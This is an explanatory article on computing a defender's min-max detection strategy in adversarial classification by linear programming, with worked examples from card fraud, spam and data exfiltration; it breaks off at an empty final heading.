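# Linear programming for a defender's min-max strategy in adversarial classification

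## The detection game and the tools needed to solve it

Adversarial classification is the task of telling attacks from ordinary inputs when the attackers choose what to submit with the detector in mind. Examples include spam filtering, malware scanning and bank fraud detection. Game theory models the task as a contest between a defender, who decides what to flag, and attackers, who decide what to send. The defender wants a min-max strategy, which is one with the best possible worst-case expected result. When the set of possible inputs is finite, such a strategy can be written as a list giving the probability of raising the alarm for each input. The defender can find this list by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, in time polynomial in the number of inputs. But the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features the defender measures, so the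 program soon becomes too large to write down.

### Why a fixed rule fails

The usual approach treats detection as classification. The defender collects labeled past inputs, fits a rule that separates the attacks from the rest, and applies the rule to new inputs. This works if future attacks resemble past ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to change them.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured how much a spammer could weaken a filter by altering messages, using a mailing-list archive of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. It missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could pad each one with up to 20 words typical of legitimate mail. A version designed to account for the padding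 missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the adjusted version missed 164. These improvements are large, but the set-up favoured the defender. The adjusted filter was built with exact knowledge of which changes the spammer could make and the penalty for each, and the spammer chose changes as if facing the plain filter.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest over many rounds, and the filter's average result kept swinging between two values. Words that made good padding in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they made good padding again.

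Other kinds of attack follow the same pattern. A malicious app can copy the behaviour of harmless ones. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, mention fraudulent Twitter accounts that acquire followers and publish posts to pass for ordinary users. A thief who wants to spend 5,000 euros with a stolen card will spend 490 after learning that the bank blocks payments above 500. Disguise therefore reduces the attacker's gain. A useful model has to include this loss, because it is the only thing that keeps an attacker from looking perfectly normal.

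### Players and payoffs

The model comes from *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021). The defender sees each input as a feature vector v, a list of feature values. The feature space V is the finite set of all such vectors. A classifier c labels each vector in V as an attack (c(v) = 1) or normal (c(v) = 0). Since the defender may label each vector either way, there are 2^|V| classifiers, where |V| is the number of vectors in V.

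An input comes from an attacker with probability p_a, the attack rate. Otherwise it comes from an ordinary user, who has no interest in the defender and whose vectors follow a fixed distribution P0. Attackers come in m types, each with its own gains and losses, and type i makes up a share p_i of all attackers. The defender knows these shares but cannot tell which type of attacker, if any, sent a given input.

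Two functions describe what a type-i attacker has at stake with the vector v. The undetected gain U_i^u(v) is what the attack earns if the defender lets it through. The detected loss U_i^d(v) is what the attacker loses if the defender flags it. The attacker's payoff against the classifier c is therefore

U_i^A(v, c) = U_i^u(v) if c(v) = 0, and −U_i^d(v) if c(v) = 1.

The detected loss may be negative, in which case the attacker gains even when detected. The detection stake S_i(v) = U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v) is how much worse off a type-i attacker who uses v is when detected than when undetected.

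Flagging a normal input v costs the defender C(v), the false-alarm cost. Letting a normal input through costs nothing. Against a type-i attacker who would submit v, the defender's payoff is

U_i^D(v, c) = −p_a · U_i^A(v, c) − (1 − p_a) · Σ_v' C(v') P0(v') c(v').

The defender's loss is the attacker's gain, weighted by the chance that an attacker is present, plus the average loss from false alarms, weighted by the chance that the input is normal. The defender averages this loss over the attacker types with weights p_i. The false-alarm term does not depend on the attacker's choice of v, so an attacker who maximises its own gain also maximises the defender's loss. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game.

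In the simple case of card fraud, Roussillon and Loiseau set the undetected gain equal to the payment amount, the detected loss to zero, and the false-alarm cost to a fixed fraction of the amount. Their data cover 284,807 transactions by European cardholders in September 2013, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. At such a low attack rate, the false-alarm term has a weight of more than 0.998, so even a small cost per wrongly blocked payment can add up to more than the fraud losses prevented.

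The basic model assumes that both sides know all these quantities except the attacker's type. This overstates what real attackers know. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse engineer enough about it to attack it. The assumption is still a cautious one for a defender who wants a guarantee, because a strategy does at least as well against an attacker who has to guess it as against one who knows it.

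### A four-vector example

In an example with two binary features, V contains the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11. For a bank, the first digit could stand for a large payment and the second for an unfamiliar merchant. There is one attacker type, the attack rate p_a is 0.2, every false alarm costs C = 2, and a detected attacker gets 0.

| Vector v | Share of normal inputs P0(v) | Undetected gain U^u(v) |
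|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 01 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 10 |

The most profitable attacks are also the rarest among normal inputs, which is convenient for the defender and common enough in practice.

Four vectors allow 2^4 = 16 classifiers, but the defender needs to consider only five. An attacker who knows the classifier will use the most profitable vector it does not flag, so flagging vectors less profitable than that one adds false alarms without stopping any attack. The five remaining classifiers flag either nothing or the one, two, three or four most profitable vectors. The next table gives the defender's payoff for each of these classifiers against each choice of the attacker.

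| Vectors flagged | Attacker uses 00 | Attacker uses 01 | Attacker uses 10 | Attacker uses 11 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.20 | −0.40 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 11 | −0.28 | −0.48 | −1.08 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| 10, 11 | −0.52 | −0.72 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.72 |
| 01, 10, 11 | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| all four | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

The best fixed rule flags 10 and 11. The attacker then uses 01 instead and gains 2, so the defender loses 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. One normal input in five is a 10 or an 11, so false alarms add a loss of 0.8 × 2 × 0.20 = 0.32, and the defender's total payoff is −0.72.

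This rule is the best guarantee that a fixed classifier can give, but it is not stable. If the attacker always uses 01, the defender does better to flag nothing and lose only 0.40. The attacker then moves to 11, the defender flags 11, the attacker moves to 10, and the defender returns to flagging 10 and 11. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same kind of cycle in their spam experiment.

### Randomising, equilibrium and the min-max theorem

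The way out of the cycle is to be unpredictable. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, distinguished pure strategies, the definite actions open to a player, from mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over them. A mixed strategy of the defender gives each classifier c a probability β_c. The detection probability of a vector v is then the total probability of the classifiers that flag it:

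π(v) = Σ_c β_c c(v).

A type-i attacker who uses v has an expected payoff of U_i^u(v) − π(v) S_i(v), which is the undetected gain minus the detection stake times the chance of detection. The attacker may know the probabilities, but the outcome of the draw must stay secret.

A coin toss between two rules shows the benefit of randomizing. Suppose the defender flags only 11 on heads and both 10 and 11 on tails. Alone, the first rule guarantees −1.08 and the second −0.72. Under the coin toss, 11 never gets through and 10 gets through half the time, so the attacker's best choice is 10, with an expected gain of 2.5. The defender loses 0.50 from this attack and 0.8 × 2 × (0.05 + 0.075) = 0.20 from false alarms, for a total of −0.70. This is better than either rule alone because no single choice by the attacker is the worst case for both. The best possible mixture guarantees −0.608.

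In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game is simply a matrix, like the table above, in which one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the entry is what the second player pays the first. If both players had to use pure strategies, it would matter a great deal who had to show their hand. In the example, a defender who commits first to a fixed classifier gets −0.72, while a defender who sees the attacker's vector in advance gets at least −0.40. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close this gap. His min-max theorem, for a defender with mixed strategy β and an attacker with mixed strategy α, reads

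max_β min_α U(α, β) = min_α max_β U(α, β),

where U(α, β) is the defender's expected payoff. The common number is the value of the game. The defender can secure it whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can keep the defender from getting more. (Usage varies a little. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, reserves "min-max strategy" for the player who minimises a cost and would call this defender's strategy max-min. Counting losses instead of payoffs turns one into the other.)

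A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which each side plays a strategy that guarantees it the value of the game, so a defender's min-max strategy is already an equilibrium strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues note that in most cases of interest the detection game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because either the attacker would switch to evade detection or the defender would switch to guarantee it.

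Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs but assign probabilities to the possibilities. He showed how the Nash equilibria of an equivalent game give "Bayesian equilibrium points" of the original. Because the detection game has several attacker types, its Bayesian Nash equilibrium consists of one mixed strategy for the defender, which does best on average over the types, and one for each attacker type, which does best for that type. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender's strategy in any such equilibrium is min-max. They add that the same holds in a Stackelberg game, where the attacker observes the defender's strategy before choosing. The defender can therefore compute a min-max strategy without knowing whether attackers will observe it.

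### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program maximises a linear function of several variables under linear inequalities. In the standard form, with a vector x of variables, a vector w of weights, a matrix A and a vector b of limits, it reads

maximise w·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

Algorithms exist that solve such a problem in time polynomial in its size, and ordinary solvers handle programs with many thousands of variables.

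A zero-sum game fits this form because of an observation that von Stengel spells out. Against a known mixed strategy, the expected result of a mixed reply is a weighted average of the results of the pure replies, so it cannot beat the best of them. To guarantee some number u, the defender only has to check finitely many pure replies, and each check is one linear inequality. In the example, if β_1 to β_5 are the probabilities of the five rules from top to bottom, the check for an attacker who uses 10 is

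−1.00 β_1 − 1.08 β_2 − 0.32 β_3 − 0.80 β_4 − 1.60 β_5 ≥ u.

Three more inequalities cover the other vectors, the probabilities have to be non-negative and sum to 1, and the defender maximises u.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each variable. For the standard form the dual is

minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ w and y ≥ 0,

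where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. If x and y satisfy their respective constraints, then w·x ≤ y·Ax ≤ b·y. The first step uses the constraints on y together with x ≥ 0, and the second uses the constraints on x together with y ≥ 0. This is weak duality: any admissible y puts a ceiling on what any admissible x can achieve. The duality theorem, also called strong duality, says that if both programs have admissible solutions, the best x meets the lowest ceiling exactly. Someone who claims to have an optimal x can therefore prove it by producing a y with the same value, and anyone can check the claim with a little arithmetic.

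For a zero-sum game written in this way, the dual of one player's program is the other player's program. The coin toss above shows that the value of the example is at least −0.70. If the attacker uses 01 three times out of four and 10 otherwise, the defender's best reply is to flag only 10, which yields −0.2 × 1.5 − 0.24 = −0.54, so no defender strategy can guarantee more than that. The value therefore lies between −0.70 and −0.54, and solving the two programs makes the lower and upper bounds equal.

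The min-max theorem follows from the duality theorem in a few lines, and computing a defence needs only this implication. Von Neumann conjectured that the two theorems were equivalent when George Dantzig, the founder of linear programming, described his ideas to him in October 1947. Von Stengel shows that Dantzig's proof that the min-max theorem implies duality was incomplete, and gives a correct one.

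### How the model came about

Dalvi and colleagues framed detection as a game in 2004 but did not solve it. They computed only one move by each side, first the best disguise against a naive Bayes filter that did not account for disguises, then the best filter against that disguise. For the special case where each change to an input either carries a fixed penalty or is impossible, they stated that an equilibrium exists and can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. They were pessimistic about the general case. With n binary features there are 2^n vectors and 2^(2^n) classifiers, and the best known algorithms for general games took time exponential in the number of actions, which made the problem triply exponential in n. They left the existence and form of equilibria in the general case as an open question. A later paper with the same main title, *Adversarial classification*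 (2018), still described computing Nash equilibria in such general games as overly complex.

Much of the work in between made the problem smaller by fixing the form of the classifier in advance. For example, Brückner and colleagues let the defender choose only the weights of a given model type, such as logistic regression, and Lisý and colleagues let both players choose a single threshold. Such games are easier to analyse, but the defender can do no better than the best classifier of the chosen form, and the right form depends on what the attacker wants.

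In a 2017 journal paper, Dritsoula and colleagues dropped the restriction and allowed every classifier. They could do so because the attacker in their model receives a reward R(v) whether caught or not, and loses a fixed amount c_d if caught. In the notation above, U^u(v) = R(v) and U^d(v) = c_d − R(v), so the detection stake is c_d for every vector. They proved that the defender can then do equally well by mixing only among rules that flag every vector whose reward exceeds some threshold, which leaves at most |V| + 1 classifiers to consider out of 2^|V|.

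The payoff suits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it but, as Dritsoula and colleagues concede, not spam, because a message that the filter stops earns nothing. Their model also has only one attacker type, and they warned that with two or more they could no longer reduce the game to a matrix. Roussillon and Loiseau removed both limits in 2021 by letting gains, losses and false-alarm costs be arbitrary functions of the vector and by allowing any finite number of attacker types. The four-vector example needs this more general payoff because its detection stake ranges from 1 for vector 00 to 10 for vector 11.

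## Specifying the game: costs, attackers and the zero-sum condition

The defender must first specify the game's inputs: the feature space V, the attack rate p_a, the distribution P0 of normal inputs, the false-alarm cost C(v), and each attacker type's share p_i, gain if undetected and loss if detected. Past data can help with some of these, but the defender mostly has to guess the attackers' gains and losses without knowing the attackers.

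### Choosing features and bins

V has to be finite, so the defender sorts continuous measurements into bins. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues did this in *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers* (2017) to detect the theft of company data through uploads to an outside service. Their only feature was the volume a computer uploads in a time window of, say, six hours, and they described normal traffic by a histogram of these volumes.

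Each bin needs one gain for an undetected attack and one loss for a detected attack. If the attacks in a bin differ, the safe choice is the largest gain and the smallest loss among them, because a real attacker then never does better than the model predicts. For example, if a bin holds payments from 400 to 500 euros, the thief's gain is set to 500. Narrower bins reduce this overestimate of the attacker's payoff, but they leave fewer past observations in each bin and add vectors to V.

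The card data that Roussillon and Loiseau used contain the amount of each payment, its time and 28 anonymised features. Their illustration keeps only the amount. The amount determines what the thief gains, so this simplification is less crude than it looks. A feature that attackers can change at no cost is worthless in this model, however well it separated attacks from normal inputs in the past. Suppose that card fraud has happened mostly at night, but thieves could just as easily strike by day. If the bank watches the night more closely, they move to the day, and the extra night alarms stop no fraud. The bank does best to treat day and night alike, which amounts to ignoring the time of payment.

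For the same reason the defender can merge all vectors that give every attacker type the same gain and the same loss. Dritsoula and colleagues describe an intruder who at each time step attacks one of several targets or none. With two targets and ten steps there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences. If only the number of hits on each target matters to the intruder, 66 merged vectors are enough. (Merging can fail when an attacker can reach only some of the vectors.)

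### Estimating P0 and the attack rate

Normal inputs are usually plentiful, and Roussillon and Loiseau consider it reasonable to estimate P0 from a large number of them, such as public messages on a social network. The difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the users. Durkota and colleagues note that a single employee rarely produces enough data for a good model, so they group computers with similar behaviour and estimate one distribution per group. In their case study of 5,864 users and 12 weeks of uploads to Google Drive, tailoring the defence to these groups made it substantially more effective.

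The attack rate is harder to estimate, since past records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. But p_a matters only in combination with the false-alarm cost. Dividing the defender's payoff by p_a changes no preference, and it leaves each false alarm with the weight

C(v) · (1 − p_a) / p_a.

In the four-vector example, the weight is 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8. In the card data, normal payments outnumber frauds by about 580 to 1, so the weight is 580 times the cost of one wrongly blocked payment. When attacks are rare, halving the attack rate has nearly the same effect as doubling the false-alarm cost. In the four-vector example, though, any attack rate from 0.07 to 0.27 leads to the same strategy.

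Some attackers do not adapt, such as a script that keeps sending the same message. Roussillon and Loiseau point out that the defender can account for them by redefining the false-alarm cost. For each vector, the new cost is the expected false-alarm loss minus the expected saving from stopping the script there. If this difference is negative, the defender should always flag that vector.

### Pricing a false alarm

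Dritsoula and colleagues assign the same cost to every false alarm, which suits a setting where an analyst spends about the same time investigating each one. Roussillon and Loiseau let the cost depend on the vector. This suits a bank better, because a customer is angrier when a payment for a flight fails than when a payment for a coffee does. In their card example, the cost is a fraction ℓ of the payment amount.

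The choice of ℓ has a large effect on the computed strategy, which flags payments of 700 euros with a probability of about 0.9 at ℓ = 0.006 and about 0.1 at ℓ = 0.074. For the average payment of 88.35 euros, a false alarm costs 0.53 euros at the lower value and 6.54 euros at the higher. A bank could defend the lower figure if it counts only the lost fee, and the higher one if it also counts the customers who switch to another card.

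### Setting gains and losses

The payoffs of 2017 and 2021 differ in what happens to an attacker who is caught. In the 2017 payoff, the attacker keeps the reward R(v) and pays a fixed cost c_d, which Dritsoula and colleagues see as lost future business. In one of the four applications they discuss, a publisher of fake news earns from clicks and shares before anyone classifies the story as fake, and then loses credibility or the ability to post. In another, the developer of a malicious app loses future advertising revenue when the store removes the app. The payoff is plausible in both cases because the lost business does not depend much on how bad the particular story or app was.

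It does not fit spam, which earns nothing once blocked, or tax audits, where the fine usually depends on the amount the taxpayer misreported. In the table, t(v) is the tax evaded and f(v) is the fine.

| Application | Undetected gain | Detected loss | Detection stake | Does the 2017 payoff fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, malicious apps | R(v) | c_d − R(v) | c_d | yes |
| Spam | R(v) | 0 | R(v) | no |
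| Tax fraud | t(v) | f(v) | t(v) + f(v) | no |

The column of detection stakes explains the pattern, because the 2017 payoff covers exactly those games in which the attacker's loss from being caught is the same for every vector. It would also cover spam if all spam messages earned the same amount.

The 2021 payoff handles all the rows, but the defender has to supply 2m|V| numbers, two for each vector and attacker type. The earlier model needs only one reward per vector and a single detection cost, so a defender with little information about attackers may prefer it if detection stakes are roughly constant. Otherwise the defender can use a simple formula to generate the numbers, as in the card example. All amounts have to be in the same unit as the false-alarm cost because the defender's payoff adds them together. The stake should also be positive, because flagging a vector is pointless if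 being caught does the attacker no harm.

It makes sense to model several types of attacker when attackers want different things. Roussillon and Loiseau give the example of a fraudster who breaks into an account, where the harm depends on the fraudster's skills and resources. In card fraud, some thieves make a tiny payment only to test whether a stolen card works. They gain about as much from a small payment as from a large one, so a defender who models only one type, whose gain is the payment amount, would hardly ever look for them.

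### Why false alarms do not spoil the zero-sum property

The detection game is not zero-sum, because false alarms cost the defender money that no attacker receives. It is still equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the proof takes three steps.

Suppose first that there is one attacker type. If the defender plays the mixed strategy β with detection probabilities π(v), the expected loss from false alarms is

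F(β) = (1 − p_a) Σ_v C(v) P0(v) π(v).

The defender's expected payoff against an attacker who uses v is −p_a U^A(v, β) − F(β), where U^A(v, β) = U^u(v) − π(v) S(v) is the attacker's expected payoff.

Next, give the attacker a new, fictitious payoff:

Ũ^A(v, β) = p_a U^A(v, β) + F(β).

For any given β, the difference in the attacker's new payoff between two vectors v and v' is p_a times the difference in the old payoff, because F(β) cancels. The attacker therefore ranks all vectors as before and has the same best replies. The defender's payoff has not changed, so the defender's best replies are also the same, and the two games have the same equilibria.

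Finally, the new payoff is exactly the negative of the defender's payoff, which makes the new game zero-sum.

In the four-vector example, when the defender's rule flags 10 and 11, the attacker earns 1, 2, 0 and 0 from the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11. Multiplying by p_a = 0.2 gives 0.20, 0.40, 0 and 0, and adding the false-alarm loss of 0.32 gives 0.52, 0.72, 0.32 and 0.32. These are the defender's losses from the payoff table, and 01 is still the attacker's best choice.

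With m types, the same argument applies to an attacker who picks one vector for each type in advance. The types' choices do not affect one another, so maximising the average gain Σ_i p_i U_i^A is the same as maximising each type's gain separately.

The equivalence applies to strategies, but the attacker's real payoff is still U^A. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the defender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but that the attacker's real payoff can differ, because converting back to it means subtracting F(β), which depends on the strategy β.

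### Committing first or moving at the same time

Much of the applied work on security games uses the Stackelberg model, which assumes that the defender moves first. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes two programs built on this model, ARMOR at Los Angeles airport and IRIS at the US Federal Air Marshals. A defender may not know how much the attackers can see. Durkota and colleagues address this uncertainty by applying Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

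In the detection game, the defender should use the same min-max strategy whether it commits first or both players move simultaneously. An attacker who has observed the strategy picks the vector with the highest gain, which is also the worst vector for the defender. In the four-vector example, the min-max strategy flags 10 with probability 0.6 and 11 with probability 0.8, and never flags 00 or 01. The attacker's expected gain is then 2 from 01, 10 or 11 and 1 from 00, whether or not the probabilities are public.

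### When the defender's loss is not the attacker's gain

Often the defender loses more than the attacker gains. If the defender always loses k times as much, its expected payoff is −k p_a U^A(v, β) − F(β). Dividing by k gives the original payoff with a false-alarm cost of C(v)/k, so the zero-sum argument still holds, but the defender must include k when computing the strategy. If the bank in the example loses twice what the thief gains, the effective false-alarm cost falls from 2 to 1, and the best strategy flags 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

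The second departure is an extra loss or saving that comes with an attack whether or not the defender catches it. Dritsoula and colleagues treat the case in which the defender loses D(v) to an attack instead of R(v), while the detection cost c_d stays fixed. This changes the defender's payoff by R(v) − D(v), which depends on the attack but not on the classifier. The best classifier against a given mix of attacks therefore stays the same, and so do the equilibrium strategies. This covers, for instance, money that an attacker spends on a disguise, which the defender does not gain. The argument also applies to the 2021 payoff as long as catching an attack saves the defender exactly the attacker's detection stake.

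This result holds only for simultaneous moves. Suppose that in the four-vector example every attack with 01, 10 or 11 forces the bank to replace the card at a cost of 1, whether or not the bank stops the payment, and that an attack with 00 does not. If both sides move at once, the bank keeps its strategy, the thief avoids 00, and the bank's payoff falls from −0.608 to −0.608 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.808. The bank can do better by committing publicly to a different strategy. If it flags 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each of the four vectors earns the thief 1, and raising those probabilities slightly makes 00 the thief's best choice. The bank then accepts more false alarms but avoids the replacement cost. It loses 0.2 × 1 from the attack and 0.8 × 2 × 0.315 = 0.504 from false alarms, for a payoff of −0.704.

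In general, the defender's gain from detecting an attack has no fixed relation to the attacker's loss. Two stolen files may sell for the same price on the black market, even though the theft of one harms a hospital a hundred times more. The game's equilibria then need not match those of any zero-sum game, and no known algorithm finds an equilibrium of every general-sum game in polynomial time.

A defender who can commit first is in a better position. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that linear programming finds the best strategy to commit to in a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs. The method solves one linear program for each vector v* that the attacker could reply with. Each program finds the defender's best strategy among those to which v* is a best reply, and the defender then takes the best result over all v*. In the card-replacement example, which has four programs, the one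 for 00 yields −0.704 and the other three yield −0.808.

Multiple attacker types make this much harder. Each type may reply differently, so the method needs a program for every combination of replies, or |V|^m programs in total. For four vectors and three types that is 64, and for 1,000 vectors and ten types it is 10^30. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem with many types is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in all cases. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

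A simpler approach is to assume that attackers want to do as much damage as possible. The defender enters its own losses in place of the attackers' gains and solves the resulting zero-sum game. The solution guarantees the defender a minimum expected payoff, whatever the attackers really want. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise such worst-case assumptions as overly pessimistic. In the example, the bank would secure only −0.808, when it could get −0.704 by taking the thief's actual motives into account. With many attacker types, the lower payoff may still be worth accepting in exchange for a problem that a computer can solve.

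### Attackers who may stay away

So far the model has required every attacker to attack. This is harmless in the four-vector example, where a thief who gets caught earns 0 and so never expects to lose, but it matters when detection carries a penalty. Suppose a caught attacker loses 5 with any vector and a false alarm costs 1 instead of 2. The defender's optimal strategy is then to flag everything. The defender gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 from catching attackers and loses 0.8 to false alarms, for a payoff of +0.2. But a rational attacker would not attack, because every attack loses 5.

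The repair is to add the option of not attacking, with a gain of 0. If G_i denotes the gain bound, the most that a type-i attacker can expect against the defender's strategy, the option adds one constraint per type:

G_i ≥ 0.

The defender now gets no benefit from pushing an attacker's expected gain below 0. In the modified example, the best strategy flags 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 1/6, 2/7, 1/2 and 2/3. Every attack then has an expected gain of exactly 0, and the defender's payoff is −0.22, all of it from false alarms.

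Giving attackers the option to stay away brings the game closer to an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether somebody keeps to the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants above all to deter violations, and to detect them quickly and with high probability if they happen. p_a must then also include would-be attackers who stay away. Records of past attacks don't include them, so an attack rate estimated from a period of strong deterrence is too low for this model.

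### A cap on false alarms instead of a cost

Many defenders cannot put a price on a false alarm but know how many they can handle. They can drop the cost and limit the false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that they flag:

Σ_v P0(v) π(v) ≤ φ,

where φ is the cap. The defender then minimises the attackers' average gain Σ_i p_i G_i under this constraint. The constraint is linear in the detection probabilities, so the problem remains a linear program.

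Statisticians have long designed tests this way, fixing the probability of a false alarm and then looking for the test that detects best. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the general inspection problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, with applications from arms control to auditing. Dritsoula and colleagues describe how earlier work on these games used the cap to deal with payoffs that are not zero-sum. That work set up an auxiliary zero-sum game in which the inspector chooses a test with a given false-alarm probability and the other side chooses how to break the rules.

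Durkota and colleagues capped the rate of false alarms, which take administrators a lot of time and are a key concern in designing intrusion detection systems. Their defender picks a random upload threshold for each group of computers. The cap applies to the average over all groups, so the defender can allow more false alarms in the groups where that helps most. Against insiders, who know their own group and the defence, a single linear program gives the optimal strategy. Over the whole case study, the computed strategies cut stolen data to between a half and a third of what simple heuristics allowed, and randomised strategies were up to 30 per cent more effective than deterministic ones. The defender loses a fixed multiple of what the attacker gains, but this multiple does not affect the strategy because the defender's loss includes no false-alarm cost.

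The attack rate p_a also drops out, because it only multiplies the quantity that the defender minimises. A defender with a cap therefore needs neither p_a nor C(v). The drawback is that the defender uses up the allowance even when attacks are so rare that the alarms are not worth raising.

In the four-vector example, capping the false-alarm rate at 0.13 gives the same strategy as setting the cost C = 2. Flagging 10 with probability 0.6 and 11 with probability 0.8 produces false alarms at a rate of 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.13, and no strategy with that rate keeps the attacker's expected gain below 2. Any cost between about 1.4 and 7.1 also gives this strategy. Just above 7.1, the best strategy changes to flagging only 11, with probability 0.5, and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.025. A cap lets the defender choose a rate between these two. At a cap of 0.10, the best strategy flags 10 with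 probability 0.43 and 11 with probability 0.71, and the attacker can expect a gain of 2.86.

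## Replacing classifiers by detection probabilities

The direct way to solve the defender's game is as a matrix game with one row per classifier. The linear program then has a variable β_c for each classifier c, or 2^|V| variables in total.

| Binary features | Feature vectors | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

Ten yes-or-no features are few for a fraud detector, but they already produce too many variables for any computer to list. In the four-vector example, five classifiers were enough only because the single attacker type ranks the vectors by profit. Several types may rank them differently, in which case this shortcut no longer works.

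We can work with the detection probabilities π(v), one per vector, instead of keeping track of classifiers. This requires proving that the payoffs depend only on these probabilities and that every list of probabilities corresponds to a real strategy.

### Why the payoffs depend only on π

Since c(v) is either 0 or 1, a type-i attacker who uses v against the classifier c gets U_i^u(v) − c(v) S_i(v). Averaging over the defender's mixture β gives

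Σ_c β_c [U_i^u(v) − c(v) S_i(v)] = U_i^u(v) − S_i(v) Σ_c β_c c(v) = U_i^u(v) − π(v) S_i(v).

The false-alarm loss works the same way once the two sums change places:

Σ_c β_c Σ_v C(v) P0(v) c(v) = Σ_v C(v) P0(v) π(v).

The individual β_c no longer appear in either result. In the words of Roussillon and Loiseau, as long as the defender detects a vector, it does not matter which classifier did it.

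Suppose one bank flags both 10 and 11 on heads and nothing on tails, while another flags only 10 on heads and only 11 on tails. Both have π = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and a thief who makes one payment does equally well against either. But if the thief makes one payment of each kind before the next coin toss, the first bank stops both half of the time, while the second always lets one through. The reduction therefore relies on the model's assumption that the total payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one vector.

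### Every list of probabilities is attainable

The first proof alone would not be enough, because if some lists of probabilities matched no mixture of classifiers, a program that searched over all lists could return a strategy that the defender cannot carry out.

Roussillon and Loiseau rule this out with a random threshold. Given any list π with values between 0 and 1, the defender draws a number t uniformly from [0,1] and flags v when π(v) ≥ t. The probability that t is at most π(v) is exactly π(v), so every vector gets the intended detection probability. (The draw t = 0 would flag everything, but it has probability zero.)

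Dritsoula and colleagues had already given an explicit mixture in 2017. Number the vectors v_1, v_2, ..., v_n so that their detection probabilities never decrease, and assign probabilities to classifiers as follows:

- π(v_1) to the classifier that flags everything;
- π(v_2) − π(v_1) to the classifier that flags everything except v_1;
- π(v_3) − π(v_2) to the classifier that flags everything except v_1 and v_2, and so on, up to π(v_n) − π(v_{n−1}) for the classifier that flags only v_n;
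- the remaining 1 − π(v_n) to the classifier that flags nothing.

Only the first k of these classifiers flag v_k, and their probabilities add up to π(v_k) because the intermediate terms cancel. The mixture uses at most |V| + 1 classifiers and is the same one that the random threshold produces.

The construction orders the vectors by π and makes no use of the payoffs. It therefore works for any number of attacker types.

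In the four-vector example, the optimal list is π = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), as the linear program will show. The random threshold turns this list into three of the 16 possible classifiers.

| Threshold t | Probability | Vectors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | 0.6 | 10, 11 |
| between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 11 |
| above 0.8 | 0.2 | none |

The two ways of computing the defender's payoff agree. If the attacker uses 01, the defender's payoffs for these three classifiers in the earlier table are −0.72, −0.48 and −0.40, and their weighted average is 0.6 × (−0.72) + 0.2 × (−0.48) + 0.2 × (−0.40) = −0.608. If we use π alone, the attacker's gain is 2 and the false-alarm rate is 0.13, so the defender's payoff is −0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.13 = −0.608.

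Other mixtures would work equally well. The defender could toss a separate biased coin for each vector, which in the example means flagging both 10 and 11 with probability 0.48, only 10 with 0.12, only 11 with 0.32 and neither with 0.08. With many vectors, such a mixture can spread over a huge number of classifiers, but the defender never has to write it down. For each input v, the defender looks up π(v) and flags v if a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below it.

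Drawing a new t for every input is safest. If the bank kept the same t all day, a thief who saw a 10 go through would know that t is above 0.6. The chance that the bank flags an 11 would then be 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the thief's expected gain from an 11 would rise from 2 to 5. Even with new draws, a thief who can keep retrying gets an 11 through after five attempts on average, so the bank should block the card after the first alarm.

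### The same change of variables in other games

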